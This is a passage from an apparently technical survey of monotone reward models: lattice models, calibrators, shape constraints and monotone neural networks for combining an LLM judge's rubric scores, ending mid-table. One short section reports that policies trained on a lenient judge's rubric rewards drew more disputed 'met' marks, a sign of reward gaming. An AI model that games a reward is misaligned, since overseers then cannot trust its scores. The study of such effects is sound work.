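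## Lattice models

A linear reward, such as one fit by sign-constrained regression, gives each criterion a single weight, so a more readable answer earns the same extra credit whether its facts are right or wrong. Designers may want that credit to depend on accuracy, since clear writing is worth little in a false answer. Lattice models allow this, and they still guarantee the direction of each constrained criterion's effect on the reward.

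Gupta, Cotter and colleagues developed the monotone version at Google and described it in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015). One task was to decide whether two listings described the same business. For example, a closed pizza place and a new one at the same address match on location but not on name, while two Starbucks cafes across the street from each other are different businesses with the same name. They attribute a linear model's poor performance on this task to the many interactions among the inputs.

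### Interpolating between stored values

A lattice model is a look-up table over a grid. Suppose a judge scores accuracy, x₁, and readability, x₂, from 0 (not met) to 1 (fully met). The smallest grid has one point at each end of each scale, which makes four corners, and the model stores a reward for each of them:

| Accuracy | Readability | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | θ₀₀ = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | θ₁₀ = 0.5 |
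| 0 | 1 | θ₀₁ = 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | θ₁₁ = 0.4 |

For scores in between, multilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the corners:

R = (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)θ₀₀ + x₁(1 − x₂)θ₁₀ + (1 − x₁)x₂θ₀₁ + x₁x₂θ₁₁

The four multipliers add up to 1, and the closer a response is to a corner, the more that corner counts. A response with accuracy 0.8 and readability 0.5 has multipliers of 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4, so its reward is 0.39. With D criteria there are 2^D corners, and each multiplier is a product of D factors.

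The grid can also have more than two points per criterion, in which case the formula applies within the cell that contains the response. Extra points make the model more flexible. Narayan, Wang and colleagues (2021) note in *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* that a lattice with enough points can approximate any continuous bounded function.

R is linear in the stored values, although it is nonlinear in the scores. Developers can therefore fit the table to comparisons with the same logistic regression as before, using differences in the multipliers instead of differences in the scores. The problem stays convex when they add monotonicity constraints.

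### Ordering the edges

In the table above, readability raises the reward of an inaccurate response from 0 to 0.3 but lowers that of an accurate one from 0.5 to 0.4. A grid edge joins two neighbouring points that differ in only one input. Gupta and colleagues prove that a lattice function is monotone in an input exactly when the stored values never fall as that input increases along an edge.

One half of the proof is immediate. At a corner, the interpolation returns the stored value itself, so a fall along an edge is already a violation. The other half follows from the slope. For readability it is

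∂R/∂x₂ = (1 − x₁)(θ₀₁ − θ₀₀) + x₁(θ₁₁ − θ₁₀)

which is a weighted average of the changes along the two readability edges. If neither change is negative, the slope cannot be negative anywhere between them. With more criteria the average covers more edges, but the argument is the same.

In the example, the slope with respect to readability is 0.3 − 0.4x₁, which is negative when accuracy (x₁) exceeds 0.75. The reward therefore penalises readability only in the more accurate answers, where designers would probably most want readability.

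The nearest monotone table, measured by the sum of squared changes, sets both of the corners that violate monotonicity to 0.45 and leaves the others at 0 and 0.3. Readability can now raise the reward by up to 0.3 when accuracy is 0, but has no effect when accuracy is 1. Designers can guarantee an effect there too by requiring a minimum rise along that edge. A minimum of 0.05 would move the two corners to 0.425 and 0.475.

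The nearest monotone table does not always fit the data best, because some corners have more responses near them than others. If every response were exactly at a corner, and the corner at 0.5 had three times as many ratings as the corner at 0.4, constrained least squares would set both to 0.475. *Deep Lattice Networks and Partial Monotonic Functions* (You, Ding and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that moves the parameters to the nearest monotone values after every training step instead of once at the end, so the rest of the model can adjust.

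Multiplying out the repaired table gives

R = 0.45x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 0.3x₁x₂

The last coefficient is negative, yet the reward never falls when either score rises. A developer who added a product term to a linear reward and required non-negative coefficients would exclude this function. Non-negative coefficients are sufficient to make such a polynomial monotone, but not necessary. Ordering the values along each edge of the grid allows every monotone function that the grid can represent.

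The edge test also requires no sampling. Written as a lattice, the earlier reward that gave its highest score to responses that were neither readable nor relevant has four edges, and the stored value falls from 1 to 0 along two of them.

### Calibrating each score

Most lattice models pass each input through a calibrator before interpolating. A calibrator is a one-dimensional function made of straight segments between fixed points called keypoints. Without it, interpolation would treat equal steps on the judge's scale as equally important, even though improving readability from 1 to 4 may matter far more than improving it from 7 to 10.

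For example, a calibrator might turn keypoint ratings of 1, 4, 7 and 10 into 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. A rating of 5 is a third of the way from 4 to 7, so its calibrated score is 0.7. The model learns these outputs together with the lattice's corner values. If the outputs never fall from one keypoint to the next and the lattice is monotone in the calibrated score, the whole model is monotone in the raw rating.

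Calibrators allow a much coarser grid. Gupta and colleagues built a model with five inputs to score how well an advertisement matched a search query. It needed 57 parameters with calibrators. The best grid without them had four points per input and 1,024 parameters, and it was no more accurate. However, fitting the calibrators and the table together is not a convex problem, so training can settle on a solution that is only locally best. The researchers found that accuracy was sometimes sensitive to the size of the first training steps.

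A score may also be missing, as when a rubric scores code comments but the response contains no code. The model can learn a substitute for the missing score or give it its own position on the grid. Either way, designers can add inequalities that keep the reward for a missing score between the rewards for the lowest and highest scores. If all other scores are the same, a response to which a criterion doesn't apply then cannot receive a higher reward than one that fully meets it.

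An unconstrained input can hold a category, such as the type of request, with one slice of the table for each type. Each edge has its own inequality, so the direction of the constraint could differ between slices. OpenAI's rule-based rewards need this flexibility because the right sign depends on the type of request.

### Avoiding millions of constraints

In a grid with two points per criterion, each criterion has one edge for every combination of the other criteria's end points. A grid with D criteria therefore has D × 2^(D−1) edges, and each edge needs a constraint if every criterion must be monotone.

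| Criteria | Stored values | Constraints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 114,688 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

Gupta and colleagues put the practical limit for a single lattice at about 20 inputs. The 14 inputs that Go and colleagues used would fit, but a rubric with 89 criteria would need about 6 × 10²⁶ stored values.

An ensemble avoids this growth by taking a weighted sum of many small lattices, each using only a few inputs. Canini, Cotter and colleagues show in *Fast and Flexible Monotonic Functions with Ensembles of Lattices* that the sum is monotone in an input if every small lattice is monotone in it and no weight is negative. Fifty lattices with five criteria each would have only 1,600 stored values and at most 4,000 constraints. Their 250 input slots would be enough to use each of 89 criteria two or three times.

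Requiring every lattice in an ensemble to be monotonic is stricter than necessary. If one lattice lowered the reward by 0.1 for a gain in readability and another always raised it by 0.2, the total would still rise, but the constraint would forbid the first lattice. An ensemble also cannot represent an interaction between two criteria that never share a lattice, so if accuracy and readability are never in the same lattice, the ensemble can only add their effects.

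Canini and colleagues therefore choose the groups with an algorithm called Crystals. It fits a small lattice to every pair of inputs and measures the pair's torsion, the squared difference between the slopes of parallel edges. In the original accuracy and readability table, accuracy adds 0.5 to an unreadable response and 0.1 to a readable one, so the torsion is (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. A purely additive table has a torsion of zero. Crystals tends to put pairs with high torsion in the same lattice. For 89 criteria, it would first have to fit 3,916 small lattices, one for each pair.

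They also prove that an ensemble whose lattices share the same calibrators is equivalent to one large lattice. In one application with 14 inputs, they merged 300 lattices of nine inputs each into a single table, which cut the number of stored values from 153,600 to 16,384. Developers with few enough criteria could use the merged table to check every edge exactly.

Deep lattice networks go further by stacking layers of three kinds:

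- Calibrators reshape each input separately.
- Linear layers mix inputs, with non-negative weights on the monotone ones.
- Ensembles of small lattices combine the results.

If any input to a lattice is monotone, the next layer must treat that lattice's output as monotone too. Every step from a constrained criterion to the final reward is then non-decreasing, which makes the whole network monotone in that criterion. The linear layers learn which inputs to combine, so fitting every pair of inputs beforehand is unnecessary. Seungil You and colleagues built one such network with 49 inputs, 19 of them monotone, and 27,903 parameters. A single lattice on the same inputs would have needed more than 500 trillion parameters.

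Gupta and colleagues, a separate group that proposed the point-wise loss in 2019, criticised lattices as computationally demanding with many inputs and structurally rigid. Ensembles and deep networks largely address the computational problem but require more design choices. The criticism of rigidity is partly valid for a coarse grid, although the interpolated function is still continuous, with kinks at the grid lines.

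### Diminishing returns and limits on compensation

Monotonicity fixes only the direction of an effect, so a monotone reward can still let excellent formatting make up for false claims. Because a lattice model stores rewards at known points, designers can write many other requirements as simple inequalities between the stored values.

Diminishing returns means that each further improvement in a criterion adds no more to the reward than the one before. *Diminishing Returns Shape Constraints for Interpretability and Regularization* (Gupta, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) combines this requirement with monotonicity on any chosen inputs. In a calibrator, no segment may be steeper than the one before it. The example calibrator already meets this requirement, since its slopes are 0.2, 0.1 and about 0.03 per rating point. If the other scores stay the same, raising a rating from 1 to 4 adds six times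 as much reward as raising it from 7 to 10. A policy that scores low on several criteria would then usually gain more by improving those than by perfecting a strong one.

Designers can also directly limit how much one criterion compensates for another. If they cap θ₀₁ at 0.1 in the two-criterion table, a completely inaccurate response cannot score above 0.1, however readable it is. Setting θ₀₁ equal to θ₀₀ gives such a response no credit for readability.

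The interpolation method also affects the reward. If the table stores 1 for a response that meets both criteria and 0 at the other three corners, multilinear interpolation multiplies the two scores, so scores of 0.9 and 0.4 give a reward of 0.36. Simplex interpolation, a faster method that averages only D + 1 corners, gives 0.4, the lower of the two scores, so raising only the higher score doesn't change the reward. The edge-ordering rule guarantees monotonicity under both methods.

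Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, define further constraints on pairs of inputs. Under their Edgeworth constraint, named after the economic idea of complementary goods, one input adds more when the other is higher. For accuracy and readability, this means

θ₁₁ − θ₁₀ ≥ θ₀₁ − θ₀₀

so readability must be worth at least as much in an accurate answer as in an inaccurate one. The repaired table breaks this rule, because readability is worth 0 in an accurate answer and 0.3 in an inaccurate one. The nearest table to the original values that obeys it is 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, in the same order as before. That table is also monotone, and it is exactly linear: R = 0.1 + 0.3x₁ + 0.1x₂. But its squared changes add up to 0.04, eight times as much as the monotone repair needed. A gap of this kind tells designers that their belief about the interaction conflicts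 with the data far more than their belief about the direction does.

Dominance constraints make one input more important than another. In the strict version, if accuracy dominates readability, a small rise in accuracy must always be worth at least as much as an equal rise in readability. The researchers found this hard to use because it restricts the calibrators too much. They recommend a looser version, range dominance, which compares only the effects of moving each input from its minimum to its maximum.

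The trapezoid constraint is one way to handle a score whose reliability varies. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Adding common sense to machine learning with TensorFlow Lattice* (2020) gives the example of coffee shops, whose average rating should count for more when it rests on many reviews. In a reward, a factuality score could likewise count for more when the judge has checked more claims. The constraint makes the range of possible rewards widen as reliability rises, so more checking cannot raise the reward of an answer with the lowest factuality score or lower that of an answer with the highest. Designers should not also require the reward to rise with the number of checks, because the two demands conflict for bad answers. In a test on predicting users' intent, the trapezoid constraint, unlike the Edgeworth constraint, slightly increased the error.

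With at least three grid points, designers can require the reward to rise and then fall as one score increases, a shape that might suit length.

### Lattices fitted to human choices

The largest application that Gupta and colleagues describe in their 2015 paper resembles reward modelling. They trained a lattice on 400 million pairs of YouTube videos to predict which one a user would rather watch next. When a user skipped a suggestion and clicked the one just below it, the clicked video counted as preferred to the skipped one. To keep the new rankings close to those of the existing system, they made half of the pairs by matching a clicked video with one that the system had ranked ten places lower. The model was constrained to be monotone in all 12 inputs and had three grid points per input, so it stored 531,441 values.

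They also suggest using the constraint for goals that clicks do not reveal. Users may want fresh videos in the long run but click on familiar ones, so a model fitted to clicks could penalise freshness. A constraint prevents that without changing the training labels. The constrained model was slightly less accurate on recorded clicks but did better in live tests of user engagement. Reward designers have the same reason to require that reward never fall as accuracy rises, if annotators sometimes prefer a pleasing error.

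Economists have since used lattices to model the utilities behind people's choices. *A new flexible and partially monotonic discrete choice model* (Kim and Bansal, 2024) uses a lattice network for the utility and constrains it to be monotonic in only some attributes. An economist could require that a higher fare never make a journey more attractive, while leaving other effects unconstrained. *Integrating Lattice Networks into Multiple Discrete-Continuous Extreme Value Choice Models* (Lee, Hawkins and colleagues) extends the approach to cases where people choose several options and decide how much of each to consume.

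Dubey, Cats and colleagues (2022), in *A multinomial probit model with Choquet integral and attribute cut-offs*, arrive at a similar design using the Choquet integral, which combines scores by assigning a value to every subset of criteria. It is mathematically equivalent to simplex interpolation on a grid with two points per criterion. Their model ensures monotonicity and adds attribute cut-offs to represent people who accept some trade-offs but not others.

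*Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) shows that lattices are still used elsewhere, in this case for forecasts that give probabilities for a range of outcomes. But none of these papers fits a lattice to a language model's criterion scores or uses one as a reward for training a language model. The nearest case is a network by You and colleagues that predicted human raters' scores for candidate results, a task with the same structure as fitting a reward to ratings. The network had ten inputs, all monotone, and was trained on more than 1.5 million examples.

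Few rubric rewards have that much data. Gaebler and colleagues, for example, had far too few rankings to estimate thousands of corner values freely. A developer with so little data could limit the lattice to a few criteria that clearly interact, or add a penalty on torsion, which Gupta and colleagues propose for making a lattice more linear. On a grid with two points per criterion, a very large torsion penalty turns a monotone lattice into a linear reward with non-negative weights. Weakening the penalty allows interactions only where the comparisons support them.

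## Monotone neural networks

A lattice stores a reward for every corner of its grid, so designers have to split a long rubric among many small lattices. A neural network has no grid. It can take all 89 criteria at once and still fit curves and interactions. It consists of layers of units, and each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant b and applies a fixed curve a, the activation function:

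h = a(w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + b)

The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, and the last layer takes a weighted sum to give the reward.

Ordinary training does not make a neural network monotone, even for tasks with an obvious direction. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, trained networks on four small datasets, including one for predicting a car's fuel economy, which should fall as weight rises. Changing a constrained input alone could move the prediction the wrong way for as many as half of the cars. In the worst case across the datasets, the share was 98%.

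### Non-negative weights

The oldest way to make a network monotone is to forbid negative weights. Archer and Wang (1993), in *Application of the Back Propagation Neural Network Algorithm with Monotonicity Constraints*, added monotonicity constraints to backpropagation for two-group classification, where the boundary between the groups often behaved unpredictably during training.

With non-negative weights, raising one score while the others stay the same cannot lower any weighted sum in the first layer. The usual activation functions never decrease, so no output of that layer can fall either. Each later layer then receives inputs that have risen or stayed the same, so by the same argument the reward cannot fall. The constants can have any sign. In practice, training adjusts an unrestricted number v, and the network uses |v| or v² as the weight.

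For partial monotonicity, the rule applies only to weights on paths from a constrained score to the reward. Other inputs can first pass through their own ordinary network.

Banning negative weights is stricter than monotonicity requires, because two negative weights in succession also turn a rise in the input into a rise in the output. Liu and colleagues examined four networks that they had proved monotone by other means. Between 28% and 43% of the paths from a constrained input to the output had weights whose product was negative, so the ban would have excluded all four networks.

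### Rewards that cannot level off

The most common activation function today is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which is flat below zero and has a slope of 1 above it. Its slope never falls as t rises, which makes it convex. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does applying ReLU to the result. A ReLU network without negative weights is therefore convex, so each equal improvement in a criterion adds at least as much reward as the one before.

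Designers often want diminishing returns instead. The example calibrator in the lattice section, for instance, turned ratings of 1, 4, 7 and 10 into 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1. No convex function fits these values better than the best straight line, which is off by at least 0.13 at one of the four ratings. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2024) gives the square root as an example. On inputs from 0 to 1, every ReLU network with non-negative weights, however large, is off by at least 1/8 somewhere.

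*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that monotone ReLU networks cannot even approximate max(x₁, x₂), the larger of two inputs, although this function is both convex and monotone. Raising any input can only increase such a network's slope in each input or leave it unchanged. But the slope of max(x₁, x₂) in x₁ drops from 1 to 0 when x₂ rises past x₁.

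For a reward, this means that criteria can reinforce each other but cannot substitute for each other. For example, the network cannot represent a rule that rewards an answer for supporting a claim with either a citation or a derivation but gives nothing extra for doing both. It also cannot represent the repaired lattice from the previous section, R = 0.45x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 0.3x₁x₂, in which readability adds less to the reward as accuracy improves.

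Monotonicity can also increase the depth a network needs. Bakaev and colleagues describe a function of n inputs that a monotone ReLU network can compute only with n layers of ReLU units, while a network with unrestricted weights needs two.

### Sill's min-max network

Sill (1998), in *Monotonic Networks*, escaped the convexity limit by taking a minimum at the end. The network computes many linear functions with non-negative weights, arranged in groups. It takes the largest value in each group and outputs the smallest of these maxima:

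R(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ · x + bₖⱼ)

Here k indexes the groups, j indexes the functions within a group, and w · x is a weighted sum of the scores. If one score rises, no linear function falls, so neither the maximum of each group nor the minimum of those maximums falls. Taking the minimum lets the reward level off. For a rating r, the calibrator above is the lowest of the lines 0.2r − 0.2, 0.1r + 0.2 and 0.033r + 0.667.

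Sill proved that these networks can approximate any continuous, differentiable monotone function. One way to see why is to give each of many reference responses its own group. A group's maximum equals its reference's reward for any response that doesn't beat the reference on any criterion, and rises steeply once any score exceeds the reference's. The minimum across groups is then roughly the lowest reward among the references that score at least as high as the response on every criterion. This is close to the target function's value if the target is monotone and the references are closely spaced.

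Hard minima and maxima make a network difficult to train. For almost every input, a single linear function determines the output, so training on that input updates only that function. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) gives this as the reason for the difficulty, and cites later versions that replace the hard minima and maxima with smooth approximations.

In November 2026, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour introduced a descendant of the min-max network in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. It passes each group's maximum through a small monotone network before taking the minimum, and adds one branch that receives only the largest input. They prove that this design can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes. They designed it to certify that simulated systems stay out of unsafe states, and the largest system had 13,659 variables,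 far more than any rubric has criteria.

### How deep and how large

Bounded activation functions also avoid the restriction to convex functions. A threshold unit outputs 0 when its weighted sum is negative and 1 otherwise, and a sigmoid is a smooth version of this step. Hennie Daniels and Marina Velikova showed that threshold networks with non-negative weights can approximate any continuous monotone function, but their construction needed one more layer than the number of inputs. Mikulincer and Reichman later proved that four layers are enough for any number of inputs.

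A variant of their example shows that two layers are too few. Suppose two criteria are each scored from 0 to 2, and the reward should be 1 for a response that scores (1, 1) and 0 for responses that score (0, 0), (2, 0) or (0, 2). These rewards are consistent with monotonicity, since none of the last three responses is at least as good as (1, 1) on both criteria. But any threshold unit that is off at (0, 0) and on at (1, 1) is also on at (2, 0) or (0, 2), because doubling the larger of its two weights gives at least their sum. The rewards at (2, 0) and (0, 2) must then add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more.

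With four layers, a network can match any monotone set of ratings exactly. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, whose own design comes later in this section, build it as follows:

1. For each pair of responses with different ratings, a first-layer unit finds a weighted sum, with non-negative weights, that is higher for the better response.
2. Each second-layer unit combines these comparisons to mark a region that contains one response and none with a higher rating.
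3. Each third-layer unit combines such regions to mark exactly the responses rated at least as high as a given one.
4. The output adds up the steps from each rating to the next, none of which is negative.

Mikulincer and Reichman's version needs (d + 2)n units to fit n responses with d criteria exactly, or 16,000 units for 1,000 responses and 14 criteria, but such an exact fit is undesirable when ratings are noisy. To approximate a smooth function to within ε on scores from 0 to 1, their guarantee uses (d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d units, where L limits how fast the function changes. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 800 units for two criteria and 12 quadrillion for ten. These are upper limits, and a simple target needs far fewer units.

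They also prove that, for certain monotone functions, the number of units a monotone threshold network needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, while an unrestricted network needs only polynomially many. These functions come from a graph problem that theorists chose for its difficulty, and a reward that combines readability with accuracy is unlikely to resemble them.

Thresholds are flat almost everywhere, so training gets no signal about which way to adjust the weights. Sigmoids have the same problem far from their centre.

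### Limiting the slope and adding a line

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, allow weights of either sign and correct the result afterwards. They train a network g whose slope with respect to each input always lies between −λ and λ, then add a straight line in each constrained input:

f(x) = g(x) + λ(x₁ + … + xₘ)

The sum covers the m constrained scores. Where g has its steepest downward slope in a score, −λ, the added linear term cancels it and f is flat. Everywhere else f rises in that score, with a slope of at most 2λ. If λ = 1 and g has a slope of −0.7 in readability at some point, the reward f has a slope of 0.3 there.

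Capping the weights in each layer keeps g within its limits. If the absolute values of the weights leaving each unit add up to no more than the cap, a change in one score can grow by at most that factor as it passes through the layer. With D layers and a cap of λ^(1/D) in each, g can change by at most λ times the change in the score.

The limit has to apply to each slope separately. If it applied instead to the overall length of the vector of slopes, a more familiar choice, the reward could never be flat in two constrained scores at once, even where annotators were satisfied with both. g could fall at a rate of at most 0.71λ in both at once, so after the correction the reward would still rise at 0.29λ in each.

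The activation function also matters because g must have a slope of exactly −λ where increasing a criterion no longer changes the output. A ReLU network with capped weights cannot always maintain that slope because it shrinks slopes too much. Nolte and colleagues instead use GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups of units, turning (0.7, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.7). This does not shrink any of the slopes.

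The reward can't rise faster than 2λ, so the method can't produce a sharp pass mark unless λ is large. This limit may help a learned reward more than it hurts, because an error of 0.1 in one constrained criterion score can change the reward by at most 0.2λ. Nolte and colleagues have no proof that their preferred capping scheme can approximate every suitable function, although there is a proof for a different scheme.

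LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, has to decide in real time which particle collisions to keep. An unconstrained neural network rejected candidates that had travelled unusually far before decaying, which were among the ones physicists most wanted. LHCb has adopted a monotone network, designed for the experiment, that accepts more of these candidates as distance rises.

### ReLU without the convexity limit

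In *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) prove that four layers with non-negative weights can approximate any monotone function if the activation functions alternate between ones that are flat on the left and ones that are flat on the right. ReLU, which is flat on the left, can therefore be used alongside its mirror image, min(0, t), which is flat on the right. For example, applying ReLU to t, subtracting 1, applying the mirror image and adding 1 gives a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays there.

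A layer whose weights are all zero or negative reverses the direction of each input's effect, so two such layers in succession give an increasing function. They also turn the ReLU between them into its mirror image, since −ReLU(−t) = min(0, t). Four layers of non-positive weights with plain ReLU can therefore approximate any monotone function, which a ReLU network with non-negative weights cannot do at any depth.

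The design they recommend drops the restriction on signs. Each input x to a layer contributes

- w · ReLU(x) if its weight w is positive
- w · ReLU(−x) if its weight is negative

Both contributions are non-decreasing in x. With w = 2, the contribution is flat until x reaches zero and then rises. With w = −2, it rises until x reaches zero and is flat afterwards. The sign of the weight determines which side of zero is flat, and training can use either sign, so developers don't need special starting values or a trick to keep weights positive. The theorem shows that a good network exists, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it. Whether the result extends to activation functions that never flatten, such as leaky ReLU, is an open question.

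*Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) also guarantees monotonicity without restricting the parameters. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, each connection between units has its own learned curve instead of a single weight. The curves here are cubic B-splines, which rise if their coefficients are in increasing order. Krasnov and colleagues therefore compute each coefficient by adding e^ω to the previous one. Since e^ω is positive for any number ω, the curves rise for every setting of the parameters. Designers can also plot each connection's curve to see what the network has learned.

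Another 2026 paper, *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, applies the constraint to selected parts of a language model to make the model more robust, not to make a reward monotone in a criterion score.

### Training freely and proving the property afterwards

Developers can also leave the architecture unconstrained and check whether the trained network is monotone, as Liu and colleagues do after training with a slope penalty. Their proof relies on each ReLU unit being either on or off. In a network with one layer of ReLU units, the slope with respect to a score is the sum of the contributions of the units that are on, so a solver only has to find the on-off pattern with the lowest sum.

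Not every pattern of active units can occur. Take f(x) = 0.5 · ReLU(x − 0.2) − 0.3 · ReLU(x − 0.6). If the second unit could be on while the first was off, the slope would be −0.3. But the first unit is on whenever the second is, so the only possible slopes are 0, 0.5 and 0.2, and the function is monotone. The solver uses mixed-integer linear programming: it represents each unit by a variable that must be 0 or 1, ties that variable to the scores with inequalities, and minimises the slope over all consistent combinations.

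With n units there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns. On a 48-core computer, Liu and colleagues' checks took less than 4 seconds for 100 units, but they consider an exact solution impractical for around 1,000. The solver can stop early with a lower bound on the slope, and a bound of zero or more proves that the network is monotone. For deeper networks, Liu and colleagues divide the layers into pairs and require each pair to be monotone, which is stricter than requiring only the whole network to be monotone.

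Wurm (2026) shows in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that checking a ReLU network for monotonicity is co-NP-complete, confirming an earlier result. A violation is easy to verify once found, but no known method can quickly rule one out for every network, and none is likely to be found. For sigmoid networks the problem is at least as hard, and probably harder. Wurm concludes that building monotonicity into the architecture is a reasonable response.

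Sivaraman and colleagues avoid the full proof by correcting each prediction as they make it. Given a response x, their tool, COMET, searches for the highest output among inputs that are no better than x on any constrained score and identical on the rest. It returns that output if it exceeds the network's own:

f⁺(x) = max { f(x′) : x′ ≤ x on the constrained scores, x′ = x on the others }

The corrected function is monotone because improving x only adds candidates to the search, so the maximum cannot fall. A second version takes the lowest output among inputs that are at least as good as x.

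The choice between the upward and downward corrections can matter a great deal. In an earlier example, the reward was 0.5 for responses that were both readable and relevant, 0 for those that were only one of these, and 1 for those that were neither. The upward correction raises the reward to 1 for all four kinds of response, which makes it useless. The downward correction leaves it at 0.5 for responses that were both and lowers it to 0 for those that were neither. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever correction fits the training data better. They also add the violations they find to the training data, so that later versions of the network need less correction.

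In their fuel economy test, a correction took a few seconds, while searching the whole network for its worst violation in one input took 48 minutes. A few seconds is acceptable for a loan decision, but policy training may need half a million rewards. At three seconds each, those would take 17 days of solver time, which could be split across machines. A network that has passed Liu and colleagues' check needs no corrections.

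### A network on top of a judge's scores

In a rubric reward, a monotone network would replace the weighted sum, which *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) identifies as the default way to combine a judge's scores. Developers would score both responses in a comparison with the same network and train it with the Bradley-Terry loss. An old precedent is Wang and Archer's *A neural network technique in modeling multiple criteria multiple person decision making*, which trained monotone networks on the judgements of several decision makers. A network with a dozen or so inputs could be small enough for any of these methods, including certification, and would need very little compute compared with the judge.

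As with a linear reward, a higher score must be better on every constrained criterion. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) notes that developers can reword any criterion that describes a fault so that it describes the opposite.

How much a network can improve on a weighted sum depends on the form of the scores. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists monotonicity among four properties that a rubric reward should have, and its judge scores each criterion yes or no. With only two possible scores, a network has no curve to fit for a single criterion, so it could do better than a weighted sum only through interactions between criteria.

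Developers may want the reward to depend on the prompt, so that detail counts for more in some requests than in others. They can safely give the network a numerical summary of the prompt as an unconstrained input, because both responses being compared share it. An unconstrained summary of the response's text is riskier. Any rewrite that makes a response more readable also changes the summary, so the network could penalise readable writing through that input.

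The scores can also lose their meaning if developers train the scoring model and the network together on preferences alone. The constraint would still make the reward rise with the output labelled "readability", but that output might no longer measure readability. Developers therefore need to freeze the scoring model or keep training it on ratings of the criterion itself.

Even a fixed judge can be wrong. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compared two judges on about 8,000 criteria written by physicians. Before rubric training, the more lenient judge marked 27.5% of the criteria as met when the other marked them as unmet. After a policy trained on a rubric reward from a judge in the same family as the lenient one, the figure was between 44% and 46% in three runs. The disagreement does not prove which judge was right, but if the lenient judge was wrong, a monotone network would have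 given those answers at least as much reward as if that judge had marked the criteria correctly.

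## What the constraint costs in accuracy and gives in interpretability

A monotonicity constraint only removes functions that a model could otherwise have fitted, so it can never improve the best possible fit to the training data. On new data, it helps when the excluded functions would have fitted noise and hurts when one of them was closer to the truth. To measure the net effect, researchers need to compare two models that differ only in the constraint. Many published comparisons don't meet this standard, and some include no unconstrained model.

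### The same model with and without the constraint

The closest matches come from Gupta and colleagues, who developed monotone lattices at Google, and from *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024), which tested XGBoost, a form of boosted trees, on public credit and bankruptcy data. The table also includes two tasks on which the Google group compared a constrained lattice with a random forest, an unconstrained model that averages many decision trees.

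| Task | Training examples | Constrained inputs | With the constraint | Without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business matching | 8,000 | 7 of 9 | lattice, 81.9% | lattice, 81.4% |
| Video ranking | 400 million | 12 of 12 | lattice, about 0.5 points lower | lattice |
| Credit and bankruptcy | varies | varies | XGBoost, AUC about 0.002 lower | XGBoost |
| Ad matching | 235,996 | 5 of 5 | lattice, 78.7% | random forest, 78.8% |
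| Page rendering | 20,000 | 15 of 16 | lattice, 63.0% | random forest, 61.3% |

On business matching, the constrained lattice classified about 20 more of the 4,000 test pairs correctly than the unconstrained one. Gupta and colleagues found the gain statistically significant, but they don't report the spread across training runs. They also tuned the lattice with the constraint in place and kept the same settings when they removed it. An unconstrained lattice is more flexible and might have needed a stronger penalty, so part of the gain may come from the tuning.

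In video ranking, by contrast, the constrained lattice was less accurate than the unconstrained one, even though it passed over each training example ten times and the unconstrained one only once. The gap was half a point, which chance does not explain with 25 million test pairs. Yet the constrained model did better in live tests. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to the recorded clicks, which cover only videos that the old system had already ranked highly. In the unconstrained lattice, the stored values for rare kinds of video fell out of order because this gave more freedom to fit the common kinds. The click data hardly penalised these errors, but they matter more in a live system, which has to rank every video.

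The random forest comparisons are harder to interpret because the two models differ in more than the constraint. The constrained lattice beat the random forest by 1.7 points on page rendering, but the constraint may not account for all of that lead, since a lattice with no constraints beat a random forest by 0.4 points on another task.

The constraint barely lowered XGBoost's accuracy on the credit data, but a logistic regression with non-negative weights had an AUC about 0.32 below that of the constrained XGBoost. Dervovic and colleagues presume that the regression was too simple, but a monotone additive model, which gives each input its own curve, did as well as the constrained XGBoost. A likelier cause is that they gave the regression raw inputs. A non-negative weight is useless on an input such as income, where a higher value should mean a lower risk of default. A rubric reward would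 have the same problem if developers forgot to reverse the scores for faults.

Nolte and colleagues report that, in a particle physics experiment, monotone models kept a few percent fewer of the genuine particle decays than an unconstrained network did, averaged over all lifetimes. However, the share they kept was nearly constant across lifetimes, except for the shortest-lived particles. The physicists considered this consistency worth the loss because they had trained the network on simulations, which cannot include undiscovered particles.

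### Benchmarks without an unconstrained model

Papers on monotone neural networks usually report results on the same public datasets. The table covers the certified networks of Liu and colleagues, the slope-limited networks of Nolte and colleagues, and the ReLU networks of Sartor and colleagues. The ± figures show the spread across training runs.

| Dataset | Training examples | Constrained inputs | Certified | Slope-limited | ReLU without sign limits |
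|---|---|---|---|---|---|
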